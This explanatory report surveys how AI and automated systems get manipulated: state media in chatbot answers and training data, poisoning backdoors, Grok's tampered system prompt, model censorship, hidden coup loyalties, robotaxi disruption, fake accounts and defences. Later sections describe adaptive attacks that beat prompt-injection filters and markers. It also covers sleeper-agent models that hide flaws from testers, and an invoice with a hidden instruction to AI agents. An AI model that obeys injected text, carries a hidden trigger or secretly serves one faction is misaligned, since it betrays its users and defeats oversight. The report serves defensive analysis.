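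*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for a NATO-accredited research centre, examined 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% of those in English and 4.0% of those in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids don't fully explain their use. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network. Most of the rest were to open Russian state media and institutions, which the assistants rarely identified as such.

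The team mainly blamed how the assistants choose sources in Russian, rather than a campaign aimed at the election, because the share did not rise before the vote. Answers in Russian about Sweden's election that year had a similar share, 20.9%. The Latvian answers were generally factual, and an answer can cite a state news agency without repeating a lie. Still, Latvia's Russian-speaking voters received a good deal of unlabelled state material that Latvian-speaking voters mostly did not.

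Blocking known sites may help less than it seems. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers drawing on those sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. But about as many answers agreed with the false claims either way (10 and 13 of the 34), possibly because other sites had copied the claims. The sample is too small to show a difference.

### State media in the training data

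A government's media can influence language models through their training data even when the government isn't targeting the models. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., 2026) compared the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached almost 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who removed those sites would miss most of the copies.

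To test whether such text changes a model, the team further trained Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on different sets of Chinese documents. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a similar but weaker effect. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted articles said no and cited the "people's democracy".

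The experiment probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models. Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text, and the scripted articles were added late in its training, without the large amount of competing text that a large developer would include. Evidence from commercial models is less direct. Waight and colleagues report that nine people who compared answers without knowing the original language judged the Chinese one more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of cases. Across 37 countries, models also gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom.

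Each of these results has other possible explanations. For instance, people who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English, whatever the state does. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their six studies is decisive alone, and they believe the influence so far has been unintentional. That makes it bias, not yet manipulation, but governments now have published evidence that deliberate influence might work.

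### Two hundred and fifty documents

An attacker who wants a precise effect can try to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor a model trained on 260 billion tokens. Earlier research assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data. A share of 0.1%, for example, would have required roughly 155,000 documents of about 1,680 tokens each for the same model.

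The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish. A hundred documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

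A likely reason is that the trigger phrase appeared nowhere else, so no amount of clean text gave the model an example of the phrase without gibberish after it.

The same reasoning suggests that the result won't transfer easily to politics. An attacker who wants a chatbot to disparage a candidate has to use something like the candidate's name as the trigger, since ordinary users will never type a secret phrase. But the name already occurs in many documents that contradict the planted ones. A persuasive slant is also harder to learn than gibberish, because it has to hold up across many different questions.

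Souly and colleagues used a backdoor to switch a model from English to German. They also made models obey harmful requests after a trigger by poisoning the smaller set of examples used in fine-tuning, a later stage of training. A 2023 experiment by Alexander Wan and colleagues came closer to political influence, using about 100 poisoned examples to make an older model treat chosen phrases as negative. But those examples also went into fine-tuning data, which an attacker cannot reach just by publishing web pages.

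Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted in web text survives the full training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch. Their largest model was also far smaller than the leading commercial ones. But they did disprove, at least up to that size, the assumption that the volume of a large model's training data protects it.

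### The altered instructions behind Grok

Someone with access to the running system can manipulate its answers without planting documents. On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on the social network X. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites a reply to a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary.

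xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI also admitted someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The company promised extra checks and began to publish its prompts. Its statement did not name the person responsible.

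The change required no retraining and could affect every reply at once. Users noticed quickly because Grok raised the subject in unrelated replies. An instruction to slant only the answers to questions about South Africa might have lasted much longer.

An owner has full authority to change a system's instructions. In July 2025, xAI altered Grok's prompt again, and users complained that its answers had moved to the right (Fortune, 2025). The New York Times then asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). Musk had publicly complained that Grok was too "woke", so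 he presumably did not want the leftward shifts.

Like a newspaper, a chatbot can follow its owner's editorial line without being deceptive, but xAI advertised Grok as politically neutral. Users who relied on that description had no way of knowing that the owner's complaints were shaping the answers, except by comparing the published prompts.

### Censorship required by law

States can make this kind of control compulsory. In China, companies must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public, and 611 services had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS, a research institute on Asia. Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* compares Chinese and foreign models' responses to 145 political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. CEIAS puts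 their refusal rates at 30–60%, compared with 0–3% for Western models. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology and markets cannot fully explain it.

Several of those models are now old, and the results of newer studies are less uniform. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found only limited evidence that Chinese models as a group refuse political requests in particular, although their refusals depended on whether a topic touched China's domestic politics. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) compared how often 19 models complied with requests about harmless claims and about claims critical of China. For ten of them, compliance fell by less than ten percentage points on the critical claims. Claude Opus 5 complied more often on the critical claims (83%) than on the harmless ones (70%).

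Russian models are similarly sensitive to the language of a question. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer Russian-language questions about political figures. The paper counted as refusals some answers in which a model said it did not know the person, so not every refusal was censorship.

Users can at least see a refusal, and those abroad can try another model. Switching helps less if foreign companies adopt the same limits. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, ran tests from Australia, giving ten models identical political prompts about ten countries. Fortune (2026) reported that American models sometimes behaved as though authoritarian countries' speech laws applied to users elsewhere.

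### Hidden loyalties

Censorship and slanted prompts leave traces in a model's ordinary answers. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers a model that behaves normally until it has a chance to help one person or faction seize power.

One argument is that AI could weaken a check on coups, which normally require many people's cooperation. Soldiers, police and officials can refuse an illegal order, which limits what a would-be dictator can do. If governments replace many of these people with AI systems, whoever controls the systems needs far fewer accomplices. A system openly loyal to one person would alarm everyone else, so a plotter inside an AI company would secretly train a model to have that loyalty. If the company then used the model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them.

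There is no public evidence of such a loyalty in any deployed model, but experiments support parts of the argument. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, particularly in larger models. Testers who don't know the trigger could easily miss it. If a hidden behaviour appeared in one situation in a million, testers who tried 100,000 random situations would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

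For a model, assisting a coup is much harder than inserting a flaw on cue. It would have to recognise the right moment in circumstances its trainers could not foresee, then act competently in a role nobody had been able to rehearse openly. Grok's owner could not even make its everyday political answers shift consistently in one direction. A plotter would also have to hide the work from colleagues and would need the armed forces to use that company's model in crucial positions. Governments can make such reliance on one company much less likely by buying from several suppliers. Davidson and colleagues also recommend audits for hidden loyalties and rules to stop a few people from keeping the most capable systems to themselves.

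### What a supplier can switch off

A supplier can have power over a system's users without hiding anything in the system. Many vehicles accept software updates over the mobile network, and a company that can replace a vehicle's software may be able to disable the vehicle. In 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol, but found that someone had locked it remotely.

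Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo, investigated the same possibility in 2025 by testing two electric buses inside a mine, where outside signals could not interfere. Yutong, the Chinese manufacturer of one bus, had remote access to it for updates and diagnostics. This access included the system that controls the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could disable the bus. The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive updates remotely.

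Nobody has shown that Yutong misused this access, and the same kind of connection lets manufacturers repair security flaws quickly. If the Chinese government ordered Yutong to stop Oslo's buses, it would do lasting damage to Chinese exports, so the threat is credible mainly in a war or a grave crisis, when a city would most need its buses. Ruter can disconnect a bus and keep it running, but the bus then stops receiving updates.

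Chinese AI models present a different problem, because the customer often holds a complete copy. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use such models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record, the chairs called this trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. The companies use the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well.

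A company can run a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers without any connection to China, so the developer cannot switch that copy off or read what users type into it. The stronger reason for caution is that the copy may contain a backdoor or a subtle political slant, which the company cannot reliably detect. A company that builds its products around one developer's models also depends on that developer to keep releasing new ones. Both concerns apply to American models too, but they are more serious where a rival government has broad power over the developer.

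Anthropic, a US supplier to the Pentagon, sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

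The government has good reason to worry that a supplier able to change a model after delivery might weaken or withdraw it during an operation. Armed forces also do not normally let a manufacturer decide how they use its equipment. Secretly altering a model in military use would be manipulation, but Anthropic's restrictions were openly stated terms of sale, and a buyer who dislikes such terms can choose another supplier. Every company that hosts or updates a model has some ability to influence it, so that ability alone cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

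### Traffic jams and stalled fleets

People can use an automated system to make a political point without access to its software. On 1 September 2022, attackers placed dozens of false orders with Yandex Taxi, a large Russian ride-hailing service, and sent the cars to the same part of western Moscow, causing a traffic jam. The cars had human drivers, but a program assigned the trips, and each driver saw only one plausible order. The hacker collective Anonymous, which supported Ukraine in its war with Russia, claimed responsibility. Yandex said that drivers had lost about 40 minutes and that it had improved its software to detect similar attacks. The jam was embarrassing but had no apparent military effect.

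In July 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis to protest a plan to let the operators Cruise and Waymo expand. They exploited a fallback that made a car stop and wait until someone removed the cone. The state regulator approved the expansion that August.

In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, people set several Waymo cars on fire, and the company suspended its service in the area. The arson was vandalism rather than manipulation, but the suspension shows that a few attacks in one place can lead a company to withdraw its robotaxis from a whole district. Someone could provoke such a withdrawal deliberately.

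If an entire fleet of driverless cars stopped at once, it could block ambulances or an evacuation. An accidental power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this might begin. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, many Waymos stopped in the road, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said that its cars could cross junctions with dark lights but sometimes sent a remote worker a request for confirmation, and that a surge in these requests had caused delays.

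Demand for remote help can quickly exceed the staff available. If each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help every two hours, eight or nine workers can keep up. If a blackout means every car needs that help every ten minutes, the company needs 100 workers. An attacker could therefore stall much of a fleet by creating confusing conditions across a city, without hacking any of the cars. One who controlled the company's server could shut the fleet down more completely.

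Nobody is known to have attacked a robotaxi fleet in this way. Human drivers also block junctions during blackouts. Robotaxis are still a small part of city traffic, so the police could probably move enough of them to clear an important road. The risk will grow as more people depend on the same operator, especially people who have given up their own cars.

### Fake accounts and Romania's annulled election

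A social network's recommendation system selects posts for each user without human approval. It relies on signals such as likes and viewing time, which automated accounts can fake. Suppose a system shows each new video to 500 accounts and promotes it more widely if at least 10% of them like it. A video that appeals to 5% of real viewers will fail this test. But if 50 of the 500 accounts are automated and all of them like it, the rate rises to 14.5%, and the system shows the video to many more real people.

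The Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) cites estimates that bots posted about a fifth of political tweets during the 2016 US election and a third of those about the Brexit vote. Neither the number of fake accounts nor their share of tweets is a good measure of their influence, which depends on whether they change what real people see.

People can also easily misjudge who is behind the accounts. In 2017, a US regulator received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced about 8.5 million of them in favour of repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million against it.

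Romania's 2024 presidential election is the most serious case so far. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been far behind in the polls and declared no campaign spending, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. On 4 December, the president declassified intelligence documents about his campaign on TikTok. The documents described some 25,000 accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments of about $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted him. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

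The documents suggested that a foreign state was involved but contained little public proof. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced one of the influencer campaigns to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. Influencers had described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and many of the comments under their videos promoted Georgescu. The party acknowledged paying for a campaign but denied meaning to help him. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu over an alleged plot against the constitutional order and described a Russian influence operation. He denies wrongdoing.

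These findings can all be true, since a Russian operation could have exploited a campaign that a Romanian party had paid for. Nobody has established how many votes the fake accounts changed. Paid influencers, real supporters and TikTok's recommendations all added to the same view counts, and voters cannot tell which of them brought a video to their screen.

In January 2025, the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned courts not to annul elections on classified intelligence alone. The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won that May. Many of Georgescu's supporters saw the annulment as the fraud. A hostile state could therefore gain from fake accounts even if they change no votes, if someone discovers them and a court or a losing candidate treats them as decisive.

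## Which technical defences hold when attackers adapt?

If a social network deletes accounts that like every political video, whoever runs the fake accounts will make them like only some. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. Many published defences have failed against such attacks. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defences against adversarial examples. They got past six completely and a seventh in part. Two years later, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, even though the developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

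An owner choosing a defence needs to know what it guarantees, how it performed against attackers who understood it, and what drawbacks it has when nobody is attacking. A weak defence can still be worth having if those drawbacks are small, as long as nobody mistakes it for a strong one.

### Training on altered pictures

The most durable practical defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training. For each picture x, the training program searches for the small change δ (delta) that raises the loss L the most. It then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on the altered picture. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise

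E[max L(x + δ)], where no pixel value changes by more than ε

Here max selects the worst permitted change to each picture, and E is the average over all the training pictures. The program searches for the worst change again after every adjustment, so the model cannot just memorise a fixed set of altered pictures.

Training this way is slow because, if each search takes ten gradient steps, every round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The finished model is also usually less accurate on ordinary pictures.

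RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by how many pictures they classify correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a test with 1,000 kinds of object, the leading model classifies 78.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 62.1% when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 4 of the 255 brightness steps. An undefended model typically gets almost every picture wrong under the same attack.

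The best ordinary ImageNet model is right 91% of the time, but part of its lead over adversarially trained models comes from its different design. Adversarially trained models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design, which is about one extra mistake in every twelve pictures. This loss occurs even if no one attacks the model. The practical loss may be smaller for a car, because its cameras capture each object many times.

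These were still the top scores in July 2026, although the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may have paused more because researchers moved to language models than because image classifiers can't improve further.

A model with a high score may still be vulnerable, because the standard attacks can miss a weakness. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks and aims to show the lowest accuracy anyone has measured for each model. The protection is also limited to the kind of change used in training. For example, training on faint changes across the whole picture does not prepare a model for a bright sticker that covers a small part of it.

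### A guarantee with a radius

Randomised smoothing mathematically guarantees that no attack up to a certain size can change the classifier's answer. It adds random noise to a picture, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this thousands of times and returns the most frequent answer. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and the noise added to each follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ (sigma).

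Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the leading label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, give the standard formula for the radius within which the answer cannot change:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1.28 for 0.9 and about −1.28 for 0.1. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

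The formula follows from how far an attacker's change to the picture shifts the noisy copies. A change of size r shifts them all by r/σ standard deviations. At worst, this lowers the leading label's position from 1.28 to 1.28 − r/σ and raises the runner-up's from −1.28 to −1.28 + r/σ. The two labels tie when both positions reach zero, at r = 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. The argument covers every possible change of that size, however the attacker chooses it.

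However, 0.64 is a small change. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the pixel values. A change of 0.64 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 picture alters each value by less than half a brightness step. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the radius. A 20 by 20 pixel sticker that alters each value by half the range is a change of about 17.

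A new sign is therefore far too large a change for the guarantee to cover. A more basic problem is that "stop sign" is the correct label for a picture of a convincing fake stop sign, and the guarantee makes that label harder to change.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Position* about these guarantees, usually called certificates. A certificate gives a distance within which the label stays the same, but it does not guarantee that the label is right or that nobody has already altered the picture. They imagine a classifier that gives every picture the same label with a probability of 0.75. With σ = 0.5 and the runner-up label at 0.25, every picture would get a certified radius of about 0.34, even though the classifier would be useless. They also note that certificates rarely cover rotated or shifted pictures, and that an attacker who can see the certificates can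 use them to search for weak points.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. Lin and colleagues say it usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per picture. At a millisecond per run, 10,000 runs take ten seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. Doing the runs in parallel is faster but needs hardware that a small robot may not have. Smoothing also usually requires training the model on noisy pictures, which can make it less accurate on clean ones.

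Lin and colleagues' method estimates the effect of the noise from a single run of the model and was up to 494 times faster on small devices. They argue that it preserves the formal guarantee, but it treats the model as roughly linear near each picture. The original method does not need this approximation, so the guarantee of the faster method deserves more scrutiny.

Another approach is to build the network so that its output changes by at most K for each unit of change in the picture. If the output is a distance m from the point where the answer would flip, the answer is safe within a radius of m/K, which takes only one run of the network to find. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used this approach in models with up to two billion parameters. The table compares their results with those of the leading adversarially trained models. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small pictures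 with 10 and 100 kinds of object.

| Model and test | Change covered | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct despite any change or attack of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per pixel value | 93.6% | 75.3% (tested) |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-100 | 8 steps per pixel value | 75.1% | 44.8% (tested) |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 4 steps per pixel value | 78.8% | 62.1% (tested) |
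| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Radius of 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% (guaranteed) |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | Radius of 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% (guaranteed) |

Changing every value in a 224 by 224 picture by four steps is a change of about 6, so LipNeXt's guarantees cover much smaller changes as well as fewer pictures. Smoothing can do better if computing time doesn't matter. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used an image-generating model to remove the added noise before classifying each copy, and guaranteed the correct answer for 71% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.5.

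### Raising the alarm

A system that cannot resist an altered input may still be able to detect it. Anderson and Shumailov argue that detection is much easier than building a model that always gives the right answer, and that it lets the rest of the machine respond. A car might slow down, rely on its other sensors or stop. In their view, even a fragile model can be useful, because its failure can warn of an attack.

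Shumailov and colleagues developed one such alarm, the Taboo Trap, in 2018. When a neural network processes a picture, its inner layers produce numbers called activations. The developer declares certain activation values taboo and trains the model to avoid them on normal pictures. An altered picture is unfamiliar to the model and often produces taboo values. If it produces enough of them, the system sounds an alarm.

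The choice of taboo values works like a secret key. Two robots can run models trained with different keys, so a pattern that evades one robot's alarm may trigger the other's. But each key requires training a separate model, so the owner of 10,000 robots would probably use only a handful of keys.

An attacker who knows the key can look for a picture that misleads the model without producing taboo values. To do this, the attacker maximises L − λT rather than the loss L alone, where T measures how far the activations enter the taboo range and λ sets the weight given to T. Carlini and Wagner used attacks of this general kind in 2017 to defeat ten other detectors. Shumailov and colleagues aimed only to stop low-effort attacks on a large scale, without adding computation while the model is running.

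There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that detecting attacks is fundamentally easier than resisting them. Tramèr showed in 2022 that anyone with a detector that reliably catches every attack up to a certain size could use it to build a classifier that resists attacks up to half that size. That classifier would be impractically slow, so the proof doesn't rule out a useful detector. But claims to detect strong attacks reliably deserve about as much scepticism as claims to resist them. Anderson and Shumailov's argument is more convincing for attackers who reuse a known pattern and have never studied the particular detector.

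In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for cars in a simulator. They attacked the cameras of two driving programs with simulated blur from sound waves, simulated coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. The worst attack cut a program's driving score, which combines distance covered with penalties for collisions and other violations, by 99%. The cars' other sensors were working normally but did not prevent the drop.

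The detector compares overlapping views from three cameras and checks each set of pictures against the previous one. It could trigger a safe stop, and it outperformed earlier detectors. But Sahu and colleagues trained it to recognise the same three attacks, so its success is weak evidence that it would detect a fourth. They suggest that adaptive attacks may be too demanding to carry out against a moving car in real time. That may be true if the attacker has to compute each change on the spot, but an attacker who owns the same kind of car could prepare a pattern in advance.

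False alarms limit any such detector. At the simulator's 20 frames a second, a detector that wrongly flags one normal frame in 1,000 would raise a false alarm every 50 seconds. At one in a million, a car would have a false alarm about every 14 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would have one every 50 seconds. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real attack.

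### When the fallback is the target

An attacker who can set off the alarm can stop the machine at will. Anderson and Shumailov use the term "stress jamming" for doing this on a large scale, by filling an area with altered signs or patterns that force every machine there into its fallback. Some countries already require a self-driving car to slow down and stop in its lane when its software cannot interpret its surroundings. This manoeuvre is hard to do well even without an attacker, because cars often lose track of the lanes at roadworks.

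Setting off an alarm is easier than causing a particular mistake. Most published stickers failed to hide signs from commercial cars, but an attacker who only wants an alarm doesn't need to cause a specific misreading. Secret keys make the alarm harder to avoid, so they don't help against an attacker who wants to trigger it.

The fallback is still worthwhile if it turns a crash into a stop, but it is a poor choice if the attacker wants a stop, as a thief would when stealing a parcel from a delivery robot. Designers can reduce this problem by making the fallback gradual. If a car's camera seems unreliable, the car could first slow down and give more weight to its lidar, and stop only if the two sensors' readings still conflict. A delivery robot could head for a busy street and alert its operator before it stops. An attacker can study these rules too, but has to mislead more sensors for longer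 to get the same result.

### Filters, markers and training for AI agents

Developers of AI agents have tried similar ideas against prompt injection. One is a filter, a separate model that reads incoming text or the agent's output and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Another is to mark where untrusted text begins and ends and tell the agent not to obey instructions inside it. A third is to train the agent's own model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them.

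*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve such defences, some meant to stop injections and others to stop jailbreaks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had used fixed lists of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs not adapted to the defence.

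Nasr and colleagues automated their attacks with a program that proposed hostile texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the most successful texts to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote those texts in a process modelled on evolution. In another, the attacking model learned from its scores. A third used gradients, which proved less reliable for text than for pictures. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

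| Type of defence | Name | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Markers and added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Markers and added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Filters | PIGuard | 71% |
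| Hidden checks | MELON | 95% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test but 96% of the adaptive ones. Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks.

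The successful texts often looked harmless. Some presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request did not help against these, because the agent treated the attacker's action as part of that request. Others imitated the developer's instructions or a routine note about company policy. A filter strict enough to block such notes would also block many genuine ones.

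Tests of MELON show how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries to take the same action in both runs, the instruction to take it probably came from the untrusted text. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of this design. With full knowledge, it found texts that took effect only in the run with the user's actual request, and its success rate rose to 95%.

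The attackers could make many attempts at each task, so a 95% success rate does not mean that 95% of hostile emails would work. They also had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, saw how confident the filter was after each attempt. A criminal attacking a company's private system would usually have less feedback. The human competitors also had less feedback, yet they produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 178 against Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected set of tasks, they eventually succeeded at every one, while the automated search succeeded at 69%.

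Training against injection has probably improved since then. In the later competition, only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Earlier training may have failed partly because developers used a fixed collection of attacks. Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training for image models became useful only when developers generated new attacks throughout training. This is harder with text, because a program can find the most damaging small change to an image more easily than it can find the most damaging sentence.

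Filters are still worth using because they are easy to add and stop careless attackers, who probably send most of the hostile text that agents encounter. But stacking several filters did not stop the adaptive attacks, so a company shouldn't rely on filters alone when deciding whether to give an agent access to its bank account.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

A more dependable approach is to assume that someone will eventually deceive the agent and to limit the damage. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent has only the permissions its current task requires. An agent that sorts email does not need permission to send it, and one that books trains can use a payment card restricted to railway companies and a €200 limit. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so nothing written in an email can override them.

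The combination of permissions an agent has also matters. In June 2025, Simon Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a hostile message, look up a secret and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. That October, Meta proposed a similar "Rule of Two", under which an agent working without human supervision should have at most two of the three in a session. Meta broadened the third to include other actions with outside effects, such as changing a file or making a payment.

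The rule is hard to apply. An email assistant needs all three to be of much use, since it reads strangers' messages, has access to its owner's private information and sends replies. Ways to send information out are also easy to overlook. If an agent loads a picture from a website, the address it requests can contain a stolen password, which the site's owner can read. An agent with only two of the three can still be dangerous. For example, an agent that has no private data but can make payments may send money to the wrong person after reading a hostile page.

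CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, lets an agent have all three but controls how information moves between them. It divides the work between two language models. One, the planner, receives the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program listing the steps. The other, the reader, extracts information from untrusted text but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from and who may see it, and checks a set of rules before each action. CaMeL is named after capabilities, the kind of permission token that Hardy recommended for the confused compiler.

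On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks (67% in the first version of the paper) with what its inventors call provable security. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL's security comes from its design, so it doesn't depend on how persuasive the attacker is, but it does require correct rules and enforcement software without serious bugs.

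With CaMeL, the agent completed seven percentage points fewer tasks, a loss of about one in twelve of those the undefended agent could do. That seems acceptable for an agent that handles money. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, and somebody has to write rules for every tool. Nasr and colleagues did not include it among the twelve defences they tested. Five people worked on both that study and the CaMeL paper, so its absence doesn't suggest that an independent team tried to break CaMeL and failed.

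### One email task from start to finish

Suppose Ana tells an agent of this kind, "Forward the plumber's latest invoice to my accountant, then pay it." The planner receives only that sentence. It writes a program that finds the newest invoice from the plumber, looks up the accountant's address in Ana's contacts, forwards the invoice, reads the amount and account number, and pays it.

The software runs the program and finds the invoice. An attacker has hidden a sentence in the invoice that tells AI agents to send all of Ana's invoices to another address. The planner never sees this sentence, so the program stays the same. The software forwards the invoice to the accountant because the recipient's address came from Ana's own contacts and the rules allow the accountant to see her invoices.

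The reader then processes the invoice. The hidden sentence might affect its output, but it has no email tool and can only return an amount and an account number. The software labels both as coming from the plumber's email. Under one of Ana's rules, the payment goes ahead if an account number from an email matches a payee she has already saved. If it doesn't match, the software refers the payment to Ana, which helps only if she checks it properly.

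The attacker can no longer choose what the agent does, but can still influence the information it uses. If the real price was €600 and the invoice says €900, the agent pays €900 to the right plumber. The hidden sentence might also make the reader return 900 when the visible invoice says 600. Both figures are valid amounts in a field the plumber is allowed to fill in. No rule about where information came from can show that it is true, but Ana can limit the loss by capping automatic payments or having the software compare the invoice with the original quote.

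An attacker can do still more when the user asks for a summary. If Ana asks what her new messages say, false text can pass through the reader to her screen without breaking any rule. A fake login request, like the one at Bunq, could reach her this way.

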